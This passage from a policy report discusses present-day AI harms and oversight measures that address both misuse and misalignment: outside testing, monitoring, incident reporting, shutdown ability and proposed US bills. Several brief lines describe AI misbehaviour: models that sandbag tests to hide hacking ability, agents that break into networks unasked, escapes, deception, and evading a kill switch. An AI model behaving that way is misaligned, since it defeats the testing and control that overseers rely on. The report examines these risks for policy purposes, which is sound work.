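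### Harms that are already happening

A fourth group thinks the debate over misuse and misalignment leaves out most of what AI is doing to people now. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues for more attention to workers and describes the large AI companies' influence on policy as regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the officials meant to regulate it. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a similar case about addiction to AI and the loss of human skills.

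These critics can reply that if the best-documented harm should come first, as defenders of the focus on misuse argue, lost jobs and dependence on chatbots might outrank an AI-assisted terrorist attack. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, who thought experts should measure dangers and the public should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. No elected body has set an equivalent limit for AI, so developers in effect choose their own.

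The other groups can answer that officials have not ignored present harms. The state committees wrote more about unequal performance than about weapons, and Congress spent much of 2025 and 2026 on chatbots and children. They can also answer that a risk may be real even if companies exaggerate it for their own purposes. Neither answer refutes Starr's point, which applies to rules on misuse and misalignment as much as to rules on work.

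### Measures that work against both risks

Whether policymakers focus on misuse or misalignment matters less if the same measures help with both. Some do, if they are designed to cover the system's behavior as well as the user's.

| Measure | Use against misuse | What it needs to catch misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Finds dangerous help a user could get | Tests of what the model does unprompted |
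| Monitoring | Spots suspicious requests | Checks on agents' own actions, including inside the company |
| Incident reporting | Reveals attacks by users | A duty to report escapes and deception before anyone is hurt |
| Ability to shut a model down | Cuts off an attacker | A switch the model cannot disable or evade |
| Identity checks | Keep out some dangerous users | Nothing obvious would make them work |

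Work on the two risks overlaps most in testing, because an agent that can break into a network for a criminal can also do it unasked. Ball suggests testing each model for hacking ability without safeguards, then with the safeguards built into the model, and then with the surrounding filters as well. The first test shows what the system could do if every safeguard failed, whoever or whatever caused the failure. Uuk and colleagues note that tests of persuasion and self-copying are useful against both risks. Tests for deception also help with misuse, since a model that deliberately underperforms on tests could hide how good it is at hacking.

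Incident reporting is a shared measure that can easily miss misalignment. In August 2026 Jonathan Snow, an official in California's emergency services office, told a state hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the news site Mission Local. Lawyers at LawAI think it is far from clear whether the attack would trigger reporting duties under the California, New York or Illinois laws. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* reports that OpenAI did tell European regulators about the attack.

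Two bills in Congress would go further, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models in an emergency. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress.

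Criminal law could change in the same direction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, which would cover some jailbreaking. It also proposes holding developers liable for systemic risks without proof of intent. The new crime would not address an agent that acts without being asked, but developer liability could.

Even so, Uuk and colleagues advise governments to analyze the two risks separately. A regulator could use the same inspectors and reporting system for both, but an inspector who only tries to trick a model into helping with an attack will not learn whether it would start one itself.
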